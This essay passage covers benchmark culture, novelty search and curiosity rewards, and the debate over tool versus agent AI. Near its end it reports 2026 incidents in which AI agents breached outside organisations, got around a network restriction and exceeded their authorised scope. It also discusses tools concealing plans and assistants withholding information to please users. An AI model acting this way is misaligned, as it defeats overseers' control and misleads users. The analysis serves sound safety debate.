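Suppose a community uses five datasets 55, 25, 10, 5 and 5 times. The differences add up to 480 and the average use is 20, so G is 480/1,000, or 0.48, and the corrected figure is 0.60. The median corrected figure for the real communities in 2020 was also 0.60. After allowing for the size and age of each community, Koch and colleagues estimated that concentration had risen by 0.113 since 2015. The example community would show a slightly larger rise, 0.125, if it had started with 45, 25, 15, 10 and 5 uses. The trend was weaker in language research than elsewhere.

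In more than half of the research communities, at least 57.8% of dataset use involved data made for a different task, even though most communities had created more datasets than they imported. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for over half of the 43,140 uses recorded across the whole catalogue.

Some concentration on a few datasets is necessary, because results are comparable only if researchers share a test. Good datasets are also expensive, and few organisations hold certain kinds of data, such as the logs of self-driving cars. Koch said in AIhub's *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022) that the study could not show whether concentration was distorting progress. Researchers who share a dataset can also pursue different ideas; a hundred groups could use the same video game to test a hundred theories of curiosity.

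Both studies provide little evidence about research on autonomy in particular. Koch and Peterson tracked techniques, and the same technique can be used in a classifier or an agent. The deep learning boom, for example, included DQN, an agent that plays Atari games. Koch and Peterson's 14 venues also exclude the specialist journals and conferences on robotics, evolutionary computation and artificial life, so their figures would not reflect any growth or decline in work on self-directed machines there.

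### What a general benchmark leaves out

Raji and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful for narrow tasks such as transcribing speech, but they object to treating a score on a particular dataset as progress towards a general ability. Their main examples are ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of language tasks. They call this a problem of construct validity, which is how well a test measures what people claim it measures. If GLUE were a good test of general language understanding, its designers would probably have chosen its tasks according to some theory of what understanding involves. Raji and colleagues think the designers of general benchmarks mostly used what was easily available.

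The same criticism applies to autonomy, because a benchmark usually supplies the task and so cannot show whether a system would have found a worthwhile one unaided. Two models that both answer 90% of exam questions correctly might behave quite differently if nobody asked them anything. Self-directed behaviour can still be scored, for example with an unannounced test after a period of free choice, as in the potion game described earlier. But someone has to decide what a self-directed learner should know by the end, and researchers who study such learners may disagree.

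### Search without a target

Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, the best-known critics of fixed objectives in this area, argue that the steps towards an ambitious discovery often do not resemble it, so a search that rewards resemblance to the goal discards them. The magnetron, for example, came from work on radar and later made the microwave oven possible. A programme that funded only better ovens would have had no reason to support the radar work.

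Their method, novelty search, applies this idea to evolving programs. It scores each candidate by how much its behaviour differs from that of earlier candidates:

novelty = average distance to the k most similar earlier behaviours

Suppose a program evolves robots to escape from a maze, and a dead end lies one metre from the exit, on the other side of a wall. If the program scores robots by how near they finish to the exit, it keeps the ones in the dead end and discards any that take the true route, which at first leads away from the exit. Novelty search instead scores robots by how far they finish from other robots, so another robot in the crowded dead end scores almost zero, while one that finishes five metres from the crowd scores about 5. The program therefore keeps robots that go somewhere new, and some of their descendants may reach the exit.

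Novelty search works well here because the maze is small. A very large space may contain endless new places to go, with no reason to expect any of them to be useful. Researchers can also easily bring the fixed task back by reporting how often the robots escape, since they are then using a standard score to judge a method that was meant to do without one.

Evaluation is even harder in artificial life, where researchers build simulated worlds in which digital organisms reproduce and compete. Some hope for evolution that never stops producing new forms, so there is no final task to complete. Counting new forms is not enough, because a simulation can generate endless trivial variations. A better measure requires some view of which new forms are interesting.

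### A reward for surprise

Intrinsic motivation is a more modest departure from fixed tasks. It gives an agent a reward for learning or exploring, in addition to or in place of a reward for the task. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed an early version of artificial curiosity in the early 1990s. A common form of it has the agent predict what it will observe after each action, and rewards it when the prediction is wrong:

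reward = task reward + β × (observation − prediction)²

The number β determines how much curiosity counts. Suppose β is 1, there is no task reward, and a robot can either press a switch or watch a screen. The switch always produces a light of brightness 2. The robot first predicts 0 and then halves its error on each visit. The screen flickers at random between −1 and 1, so the best prediction is 0, and its squared error is always 1.

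| Visit | Squared error at the switch | Squared error at the screen | Fall in error at the switch | Fall in error at the screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | – | – |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 1 | 0.19 | 0 |

A robot with this reward prefers the switch at first, but from the third visit it gets more reward from the screen and may watch it forever. One remedy is to reward the fall in error instead of the error itself. The robot then gets no reward for watching the screen, because its predictions of the screen never improve. Once it has mastered the switch, it has a reason to look for something else to learn.

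Whether this counts as autonomy depends on which goals one means. The designer wrote the formula, which is based on prediction errors, and the robot cannot change it. In this respect curiosity is a fixed objective, which training maximises in the same way as a game score. But the designer did not choose the switch, because the robot's target at any moment depends on what it has already learned. In a richer environment, the designer might not be able to predict what it will pursue next. People do not choose to be curious either, yet we usually say that they set their own goals when curiosity leads them to take up the piano.

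Some researchers go further and build "autotelic" agents, which generate their own tasks and practise them. An agent in a room of blocks might try to stack two, then three, and spend most of its time on whichever task it is improving at fastest. Here too the designer supplies a range of possible tasks and a rule for choosing among them. By the definitions given at the start, such an agent sets some of its own goals but not the values by which it selects them. These methods still use a training objective, but it determines the agent's particular goals less directly. An agent that chooses its own goals is harder to predict, which is a disadvantage for safety.

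### The case for fixed tasks

The speech contest of 1987 suggests that a shared score can help unpopular ideas. According to John Makhoul, who worked on BBN's system, linguists had dismissed its approach as "dumb engineering". They could no longer do so once it transcribed more words correctly than the rule-based systems did. Neural networks later benefited in the same way. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls that the stigma around deep learning began to change only after striking results on a familiar benchmark. In the 1970s, by contrast, an outsider would have had to impress the researchers DARPA already funded.

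Benchmarks also seem to have worked better than statistical theory would suggest. Statisticians recommend keeping test data secret, since repeated use lets researchers fit their methods to it, but the machine learning community published its test sets for everyone to use. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Small gains remain unreliable, however. *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, a position paper from 2026, cites evidence that changing a training run's random seed can change a result by more than a reported improvement. This is a reason to distrust a gain of half a point, but not one as large as AlexNet's in 2012, when its error on ImageNet was over ten points lower than any rival's.

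Reinforcement learning is the clearest counterexample to the idea that fixed tasks favour prediction over action. Raji and colleagues list its benchmarks as Atari games, StarCraft, Dota 2 and Go. These games reward moves whose benefits come only later, so the benchmarks encouraged people to build goal-directed systems, though not systems that choose their own goals.

Research on curiosity gained attention partly through video games used as benchmarks. In 2016 Marc Bellemare and colleagues showed that an agent learned a video game faster when it received a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. This gave other researchers a reason to use intrinsic motivation to raise scores, but no particular reason to study what a curious agent does without a score to raise. The complaint about benchmarks is most plausible for research on that question.

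### Benchmarks, hardware and money

The timing suggests that benchmarks alone did not produce a monoculture in machine learning research. Koch and Peterson date the spread of benchmarking from 1987, but several kinds of model, including decision trees, Bayesian networks and support vector machines, competed for the next 25 years. If a single score were enough to narrow the field, the narrowing should have begun much earlier.

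The change around 2012 was in the supply of data and computing power. AlexNet closely resembled LeNet, a network from 1989, but had 60 million parameters instead of about 10,000. Its designers could train it because they had 1.3 million labelled images and graphics processors built for video games. Other methods gained less from the extra data and computing power. Researchers might therefore have moved to neural networks even without a leaderboard, because the networks worked.

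Companies with large stores of data also had good commercial reason to back methods that improve with more of it. Koch and Peterson report that Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion on AI in 2022, compared with just over $6 billion in US government spending on AI research. Lotfi and colleagues cite Klinger and colleagues' analysis of 110,000 papers, which found that the variety of topics in AI research had stopped growing and that work involving companies was less varied than academic work.

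These causes are hard to separate because they reinforced one another. ImageNet, for example, was both a benchmark and the training data that made AlexNet possible. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* describes another feedback loop, in which benchmarks rewarded accuracy, large networks excelled at it, and the opacity of those networks made it harder for researchers to judge them in any other way. Benchmarks may therefore have accelerated the narrowing of research without starting it.

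Lotfi, Lehman and colleagues concede that nobody can observe the discoveries that benchmarks prevented. They draw a comparison to conservation, where people protect species without knowing which ones will prove essential. This is a reasonable argument for keeping some variety in research, but it doesn't show how much research benchmarks have suppressed. All of their historical examples also eventually succeeded. One is the 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, a method for producing images. Its authors did not claim better samples than existing methods, and a reviewer thought it might not be strong enough, but a leading conference accepted it.

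Fields adopted shared tests at different times, which could provide better evidence. Speech recognition adopted them in 1987, and face recognition in a programme that began in 1993. Researchers could compare the topics funded in each field before and after its first major benchmark with those funded in fields that did not yet have one. They would need grant records, including rejected applications, to see what researchers wanted to do but could not pay for. The studies by Koch and his co-authors count papers and datasets, which show only what researchers published.

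### Saturated tests and questions without an agreed answer

According to Lotfi and colleagues, the best systems were close to the maximum score on most leading benchmarks by mid-2026. They cite a study of sixty language-model benchmarks in which this saturation had become normal, and say the field usually responds by building a harder test of the same kind. Many newer tests score agents on long tasks (discussed in the next section). These tests reward agents for working without supervision, but only towards an assigned goal.

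Lotfi and colleagues are more concerned about research on safety. People have to work out through debate what it means for a system to be safe or aligned, whereas whether a photograph contains a bird does not depend on who is judging. If researchers settle on a convenient score too early, they may improve the score without improving safety. For example, a score for obedience alone would favour a model that obeys every request to stop, including the forged ones in the shutdown tests described earlier.

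Research can apparently win support without an agreed score. Major conferences gave awards to research on alignment and safety between 2023 and 2025, leading companies set up teams for it, and several governments founded AI safety institutes. Public concern about a problem can evidently attract money before anyone knows how to measure progress on it. Research on open-ended evolution has no comparable public concern behind it.

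To protect work that is harder to measure, Lotfi and colleagues suggest that conferences rank papers separately for novelty and for benchmark results, and accept the best from each list. They would also draw lots among submissions of nearly equal quality, as some science funders already do with grant applications. Critics may fear that this would protect unproductive projects, and Lotfi and colleagues accept that some would fail. A lottery for research grants would also help researchers learn what unconventional projects produce when they are funded. Researchers could follow winners and losers for several years and compare their results, since only chance would have decided who got the money.

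## Support for building agents and support for building predictors

People concerned with AI safety were arguing over whether to build agents years before companies sold any. Some wanted systems that give advice and leave the action to people. Others thought such systems would be less intelligent than agents and would lose to them in the market and in war. Developers later trained very large predictors and then turned them into agents, which doesn't exactly match what either side expected.

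### Tool AI

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why he would not recommend donating to the institute. The institute hoped to make a future superintelligent agent safe by giving it the right goal. Karnofsky thought such an agent would have a more than 90% chance of causing disaster, even if 100 experts had checked the argument for its safety. He also complained that the institute had ignored a safer kind of system.

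Karnofsky compared two kinds of program, tools and agents. Both begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the existing data. A tool then reports that action, its likely effects and the alternatives, whereas an agent carries it out. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the user free to ignore it. Programmers can usually separate the calculation from the execution, so they can leave the execution out. Karnofsky thought the tool should be the default picture of advanced AI, because practically all software could already run this way. He distinguished a tool from an agent locked in a box, which might try to get out.

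In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute preferred to call the "Tool AI" proposal a "non-self-modifying planning Oracle". The name emphasizes that the system searches for plans before it displays anything. Its summary of the plan it selects may leave out a side effect that the user would have cared about.

Karnofsky had already answered three other objections. If improving an AI required it to rewrite itself, the process could stop after a fixed number of rounds and deliver another tool. If the tool needed more data, it could explain what to collect and why, and people could gradually drop the steps of human review that had proved unnecessary. Someone who built an agent to gain power would be ignoring ordinary caution and would probably ignore safety theory too, so the remedy would be security measures.

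The answer about data weakens his distinction. A good record may justify removing each step of review, but after people remove enough steps, the program carries out its own proposals.

### AI as a collection of services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued against relying on one general agent. People value AI for particular services, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and no single service needs every ability. A society could therefore have general AI in the form of many specialised systems, including some that develop new services on request. Drexler called this "comprehensive AI services".

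An agent told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap test subjects, unless its goal somehow ruled this out. In Drexler's alternative, separate systems would model cells, plan experiments and compare proposals, while people decided which projects to fund and which treatments to try on patients. The law already requires human oversight of much of this work, so a system that bypassed it would not be doing the work as required.

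Drexler also doubted that competition would force people to hand over important decisions. He accepted that speed matters in tactical decisions, such as launching a defensive missile or trading shares. But strategic plans take effect over months or years, and a system that can make an excellent decision could instead offer several excellent options. A person in a hurry could choose among them in seconds.

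This argument is compatible with reinforcement learning and with some kinds of agent. Drexler counted agents with bounded tasks among the services, so a coding agent that repairs a fault and stops would fit his model. He thought open-ended agents offered little extra value, but expected people to build them unless prevented, because so many wanted to. He also warned that interacting services might develop unintended agent-like behaviour. The Hugging Face break-in, in which agents with separate tasks cooperated, resembles this.

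### The cost of waiting for a person

The writer Gwern disagreed with Karnofsky in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. His first argument is economic. Users of a map want to arrive, and directions are only a substitute for a car that takes them there. A person who must approve every action also slows the system down, and the faster the system becomes, the more this matters. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the size of the effect:

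speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h) / s)

where h is the share of the original time that the person takes and s is how many times faster the machine becomes. Suppose a task takes 50 minutes of machine time and 10 minutes of human checking. If the machine becomes ten times faster, the whole task takes 15 minutes, a speed-up of only four, and the person now accounts for two-thirds of the time. Removing the check would have saved 17% of the time before the improvement, but saves 67% after it. Even an infinitely fast machine could not make the task more than six times faster with the check in place.

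Gwern added that the person may stop being useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, he writes, players increasingly won by exploiting human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick. Drivers who follow GPS directions may likewise lose the knowledge needed to notice a bad route.

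These points are strong for tasks that require many small, fast decisions. A coding agent may issue hundreds of commands in an afternoon, and few users want to approve each one. But these points do not show that people must also let the agent decide which program to write. Drexler could therefore be right about strategic choices even if Gwern is right about the steps that carry them out. Competition favours letting agents choose means much more clearly than it favours letting them set goals.

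### Choosing what to learn from

Gwern considered his second argument more important. He thought agents would also be better at prediction, because a system learns more efficiently if it can choose its own data and decide how much computation to spend on each problem.

Choosing each test based on earlier results can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose a drug becomes toxic at some unknown dose between 0 and 100 milligrams, and each test reveals whether one dose is toxic. A researcher who tests doses at random needs about 200 tests, on average, to narrow the limit to a range of one milligram, while one who always tests the middle of the remaining range needs seven.

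Gwern found such choices at every level of machine learning. Attention mechanisms let a network concentrate on part of its input, other methods choose which examples to train on, and automated searches choose the design of the network. He also offered what he called a trivial proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always act as a tool by refraining from action. He noted that this assumes enough data for the agent to learn when acting doesn't help. The proof also compares only performance and doesn't account for how much damage a mistaken action does.

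The argument depends on a very broad idea of agency. GPT-3 uses attention throughout, but next-token prediction trained it to do so, and attending to an earlier word is not an attempt to change what happens next. Choosing which dose of a drug to test next is closer to goal-directed behaviour, since the researcher picks the dose for the information it will provide. But a short program can choose doses on the same basis without having any preference about the drug. Bengio and colleagues use this in their design, where separate code chooses the experiments.

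Gwern's best evidence is AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's leading Go players. It first learned to predict human moves, which brought it to the level of a professional. Playing against itself then made it superhuman, partly because it explored positions that never occurred in the human games. Fixed records lack such positions, and rarely show an expert's worst mistakes, because both seldom occur when people play.

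### When the best plan is to use the planner

Stuart Armstrong's post *Tools want to become agents* argues that, for many goals, a tool asked for the best plan would find that the best plan is to let the tool itself act. The tool is one of the resources available for reaching the goal, and it may be better at the work than anyone else.

Suppose a delivery company asks a planning program how to cut costs. The company would save 5% if staff changed the routes each morning, and 12% if the program changed them every minute. A program that ranks plans by savings will put the second plan first, even if it has no preference about whether it is used. Armstrong suggests that a tool might also be motivated to conceal this part of its plan. To have that motive, the tool would need a preference about what happens after it answers, and ranking plans does not by itself give it one.

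Commenters objected that a tool told to do a limited task and then stop would stop. One reply was that the plan itself could still make the tool an agent, even if the tool stopped after giving it. Another reply conceded that it was unclear how far the toy example applied to real systems. One commenter asked how to keep people from making a tool more like an agent when each small step seemed like a good idea at the time.

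Developers wrote the scaffolds that turned language models into agents, so no model had to recommend the change itself. Armstrong's argument remains relevant if companies ask models how to organise their work, but it does not explain how the first agents appeared. Gwern's economic argument explains more of that history, because agents could do work that users would otherwise have done themselves.

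Karnofsky's distinction survived in a weaker form. Separating proposals from execution is as easy to program as he expected, since a scaffold can still ask for approval before it runs a command. But he imagined that the user would see a list of options with the scores used to choose between them, and a language model usually offers only a command and perhaps an explanation, which is less helpful.

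Training on human approval weakens Karnofsky's argument that Google Maps has no reason to trick its user. The argument is persuasive for a program that scores routes by distance and traffic, but less so for an assistant trained to give answers that people like, even if it can only display text. Drexler saw part of this danger. He thought advice could be excellent without being designed to win acceptance, but that competition might still favour systems with perversely appealing messages.

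### Sutton's case against starting from text

Richard Sutton, who invented many of the main methods of reinforcement learning, argues that prediction is a poor foundation for intelligence. The heading of *Richard Sutton*, his 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, calls large language models a "dead end". In the interview, Sutton makes the more specific claim that building these models without a goal means starting in the wrong place.

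Sutton defines intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. When Patel suggested that a language model has the goal of predicting the next token, Sutton replied that this is not a goal, because predicting tokens does not influence them. Patel agreed that it was not a goal about the external world. Butlin came to a similar conclusion about base models. Bengio also thinks pure predictors lack goals but, unlike Sutton, regards this as their main attraction.

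Sutton has two further reasons for rejecting text as a foundation. First, he thinks imitating what people say does not teach a model what is right to say, whereas a reward defines the right action and makes it possible to test prior knowledge. Second, language models do not learn from use. If a user gives a surprising answer, the parameters stay the same. Sutton considers this a serious limit because the world is too large for anyone to teach a system everything in advance. For example, a new employee becomes useful by learning about particular clients and colleagues, whom no training set could describe in full.

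Patel replied that imitation gives reinforcement learning a starting point. A model trained on text gets some answers right, and a reward can then strengthen whatever produced them. He pointed out that models trained this way had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton accepted that a system searching for a proof can have a goal, but said that mathematics is mainly computation, while a system has to learn the consequences of physical actions by trying them.

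The experiments with language models support Patel's view of where to start today. Qin and colleagues' base models could already repair many software faults, and Mehta and colleagues' model needed examples to imitate before it could learn much from a reward. In both cases, training on prediction produced abilities that would have been hard to learn from scratch through reinforcement learning. It also produced most of the range of subjects that a current model can handle.

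Sutton's claim is about what will win eventually, so these results don't refute it. He bases it on a pattern in AI's history he calls the "bitter lesson": methods that build in human knowledge do well at first, then lose to methods that rely on learning and computation. He admits that starting with human knowledge need not be harmful, but says that in practice researchers have trouble abandoning it. AlphaZero, which learned Go without human games, surpassed AlphaGo, which had started from them. But Go has exact rules and an indisputable winner, and a program can easily play millions of games, while office work has none of these advantages.

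### The era of experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton argue that the supply of human text good enough to improve a strong model is running out, and that text cannot contain discoveries nobody has made. They propose training agents on data from their own actions, because an agent can keep producing new data, and the data improve as the agent does.

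The main example in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" is AlphaProof, a formal mathematics system that started with about a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof-checking program. AlphaProof supports the case for learning from experience, but also Patel's position, because it started from human work.

They expect future agents to differ from chatbots in four ways. An agent would learn over months or years instead of in short conversations, and would act through computers and instruments as well as text. Its rewards would come from measured results, and it would plan by predicting the effects of its actions instead of imitating human reasoning. For example, a fitness assistant might follow a user's sleep and activity for months and suggest something unpleasant today because it should help later.

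The change in rewards matters most for the question of goals. In current human feedback, a rater judges an answer before anyone has seen its consequences. Silver and Sutton think this limits performance, since a rater may reject a good idea that looks odd. They would reward the fitness assistant for heart rate, sleep and steps, and a science agent for measured levels of carbon dioxide. A second network would choose and combine these measurements to suit the user's request, and would be gradually adjusted according to the user's satisfaction.

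Rewards like these give an agent a reason to affect the world, which is what Bengio and colleagues forbid in training their Predictor. Like any measurement, they can also be high when the user's goal hasn't been met. An assistant rewarded for recorded steps would score well if the user attached the tracker to a dog. The user might notice and complain, so the second network could fix this fault. But an agent that learns over years can also learn what keeps users satisfied, including withholding information from them. Silver and Sutton argue only that such a system could be steered, and they present their design as one possible sketch.

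They also say that researchers largely set aside learning from experience when language models arrived, because agents trained in simulators had never progressed to open-ended problems in the real world. Their chart shows reinforcement learning's share of the field's effort and computation falling and then rising again, but it is an illustration and does not plot measured data.

Investors have since backed attempts to build such learners without starting from human text. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin announce that the venture capital firm Sequoia is supporting Silver's new London laboratory, which plans to use no pre-training. Sequoia's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* describes Oak Lab, which Sutton founded with a former student to build agents that never stop learning. In it, Sutton credits language models with roughly a quarter of intelligence, a milder judgement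 than "dead end". Both pages are good evidence of where some money is going, but because they are an investor's promotional material, they do little to show that the approach will work.

### The turn to agent training

Most of the move towards agents followed the mixed approach that Patel defended. By early 2025, Silver and Sutton could point to language models that learned from running their own code, prototype agents that operated a computer through its ordinary screen interface, and a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek that the right incentives had led a model to develop problem-solving strategies by itself.

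Companies began to supply environments for training agents by reinforcement learning. Labelbox, a sponsor of Patel's interview, advertised realistic ones, and Surge AI, where Mehta and colleagues work, built the office tasks for their experiment. These environments are the counterpart of labelled datasets. Somebody has to write the task, set up the software and decide how to score the outcome, so human judgement enters through the design of the reward instead of through examples to copy.

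Evaluation also changed, with METR measuring a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. It estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. The faster rate multiplies the horizon by about 17 in a year, and the slower one by less than four.

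These figures are less precise than they look. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives a doubling time of roughly four months. METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026 with an estimate of at least 16 hours, but it considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks.

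The acceleration coincided with the spread of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Base models, data and scaffolds also improved over the same years, so the timing alone is not enough to credit reinforcement learning.

ARC-AGI-3 tests something closer to exploration. The ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026 as a set of game-like environments that come without instructions, so the player has to work out what counts as winning. People can solve all of them. The foundation's published scores for AI systems rose very quickly:

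| Date in 2026 | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March release | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, standard scaffold | 62.7% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, scaffold using OpenAI's context management | 99.9% |

The last two rows come from the same model on the same day, but with different scaffolds. Their scores differ by 37 points, more than the whole gain between March and July, so the score measures the model and scaffold together. The foundation uses the standard scaffold to compare companies. The benchmark also departs only partly from assigned tasks, because the designers of each game decided in advance what counted as winning.

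Both tests reward work on agents in a way that exam benchmarks did not. A pure predictor has no time horizon until someone runs it in a loop. A laboratory that improves only a predictor's calibration (how well its probabilities match what happens) cannot show that progress on either test.

### LawZero's place in a market for agents

Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, is the most prominent organised effort to build predictors rather than agents. It grew out of Mila, the Quebec AI institute he founded. Its theorem about disinterested predictors is only part of its programme. LawZero also expects to offer the Scientist AI as a guardrail that examines another system's actions and history, estimates whether the next step could cause harm, and blocks it if necessary. It expects researchers to use the Predictor to generate and weigh hypotheses in fields such as medicine and climate science.

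The guardrail is a partial answer to Gwern's economic argument. In the earlier example, ten minutes of human checking limited the task to a sixfold speed-up. If an automatic check took 30 seconds, the limit would be a hundredfold, and the company would have much less reason to remove the check. This works only if the guardrail is accurate, because blocking many harmless actions would also cause delays, and missing harmful ones would create false confidence.

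A guardrail also needs an agent to guard, so LawZero's programme is easier to fund and adopt than a demand that companies stop building agents. But it means giving up Karnofsky's hope that tools would be the normal form of advanced AI. LawZero says its current research includes agentic extensions of the Predictor. The practical dispute is therefore more about which part of the system should contain the goals, and whether people can inspect that part, than about whether to have agents.

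LawZero proposes experiments to test its assumptions, and their results would matter more than further argument. A predictor that matched leading models on scientific questions at similar cost would undermine both Gwern's claim that tools must be less intelligent than agents and Sutton's claim that prediction is the wrong foundation. If it fell well behind, it would be useful mainly as a guardrail, and even then it might fail to understand what a stronger agent was planning.

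### The training pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, two of the leading companies interrupted reinforcement learning because of misconduct by their own agents. One was OpenAI, which acted after the Hugging Face break-in. On 18 August it announced that it had put a two-week pause on reinforcement learning aimed at deployment (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, August 2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until it restarted on 28 August. Six days later OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers.

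Anthropic described a narrower pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). After its models breached outside organisations during misconfigured tests, it halted external cyber evaluations and suspended its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It launched another model, Claude Opus 5.5, on 22 September.

OpenAI's second pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that training would resume only when OpenAI was confident it had additional safeguards. At the end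 of the month Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

The pauses are evidence against the strongest version of the competitive argument, that competition prevents any company from stopping. Gwern allowed that fear of rare disasters might slow or prevent the adoption of agents, though he thought the pressure to build them would remain. The August pauses fit that view, since work resumed within weeks. The September pause is a better test of how much delay a leading company will accept, because its condition was open-ended.

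OpenAI's pause applied to tool use, roughly following the distinction Karnofsky drew in 2012 between calculating an action and carrying it out. But the condition it gave for resuming was better safeguards, not a different training objective.
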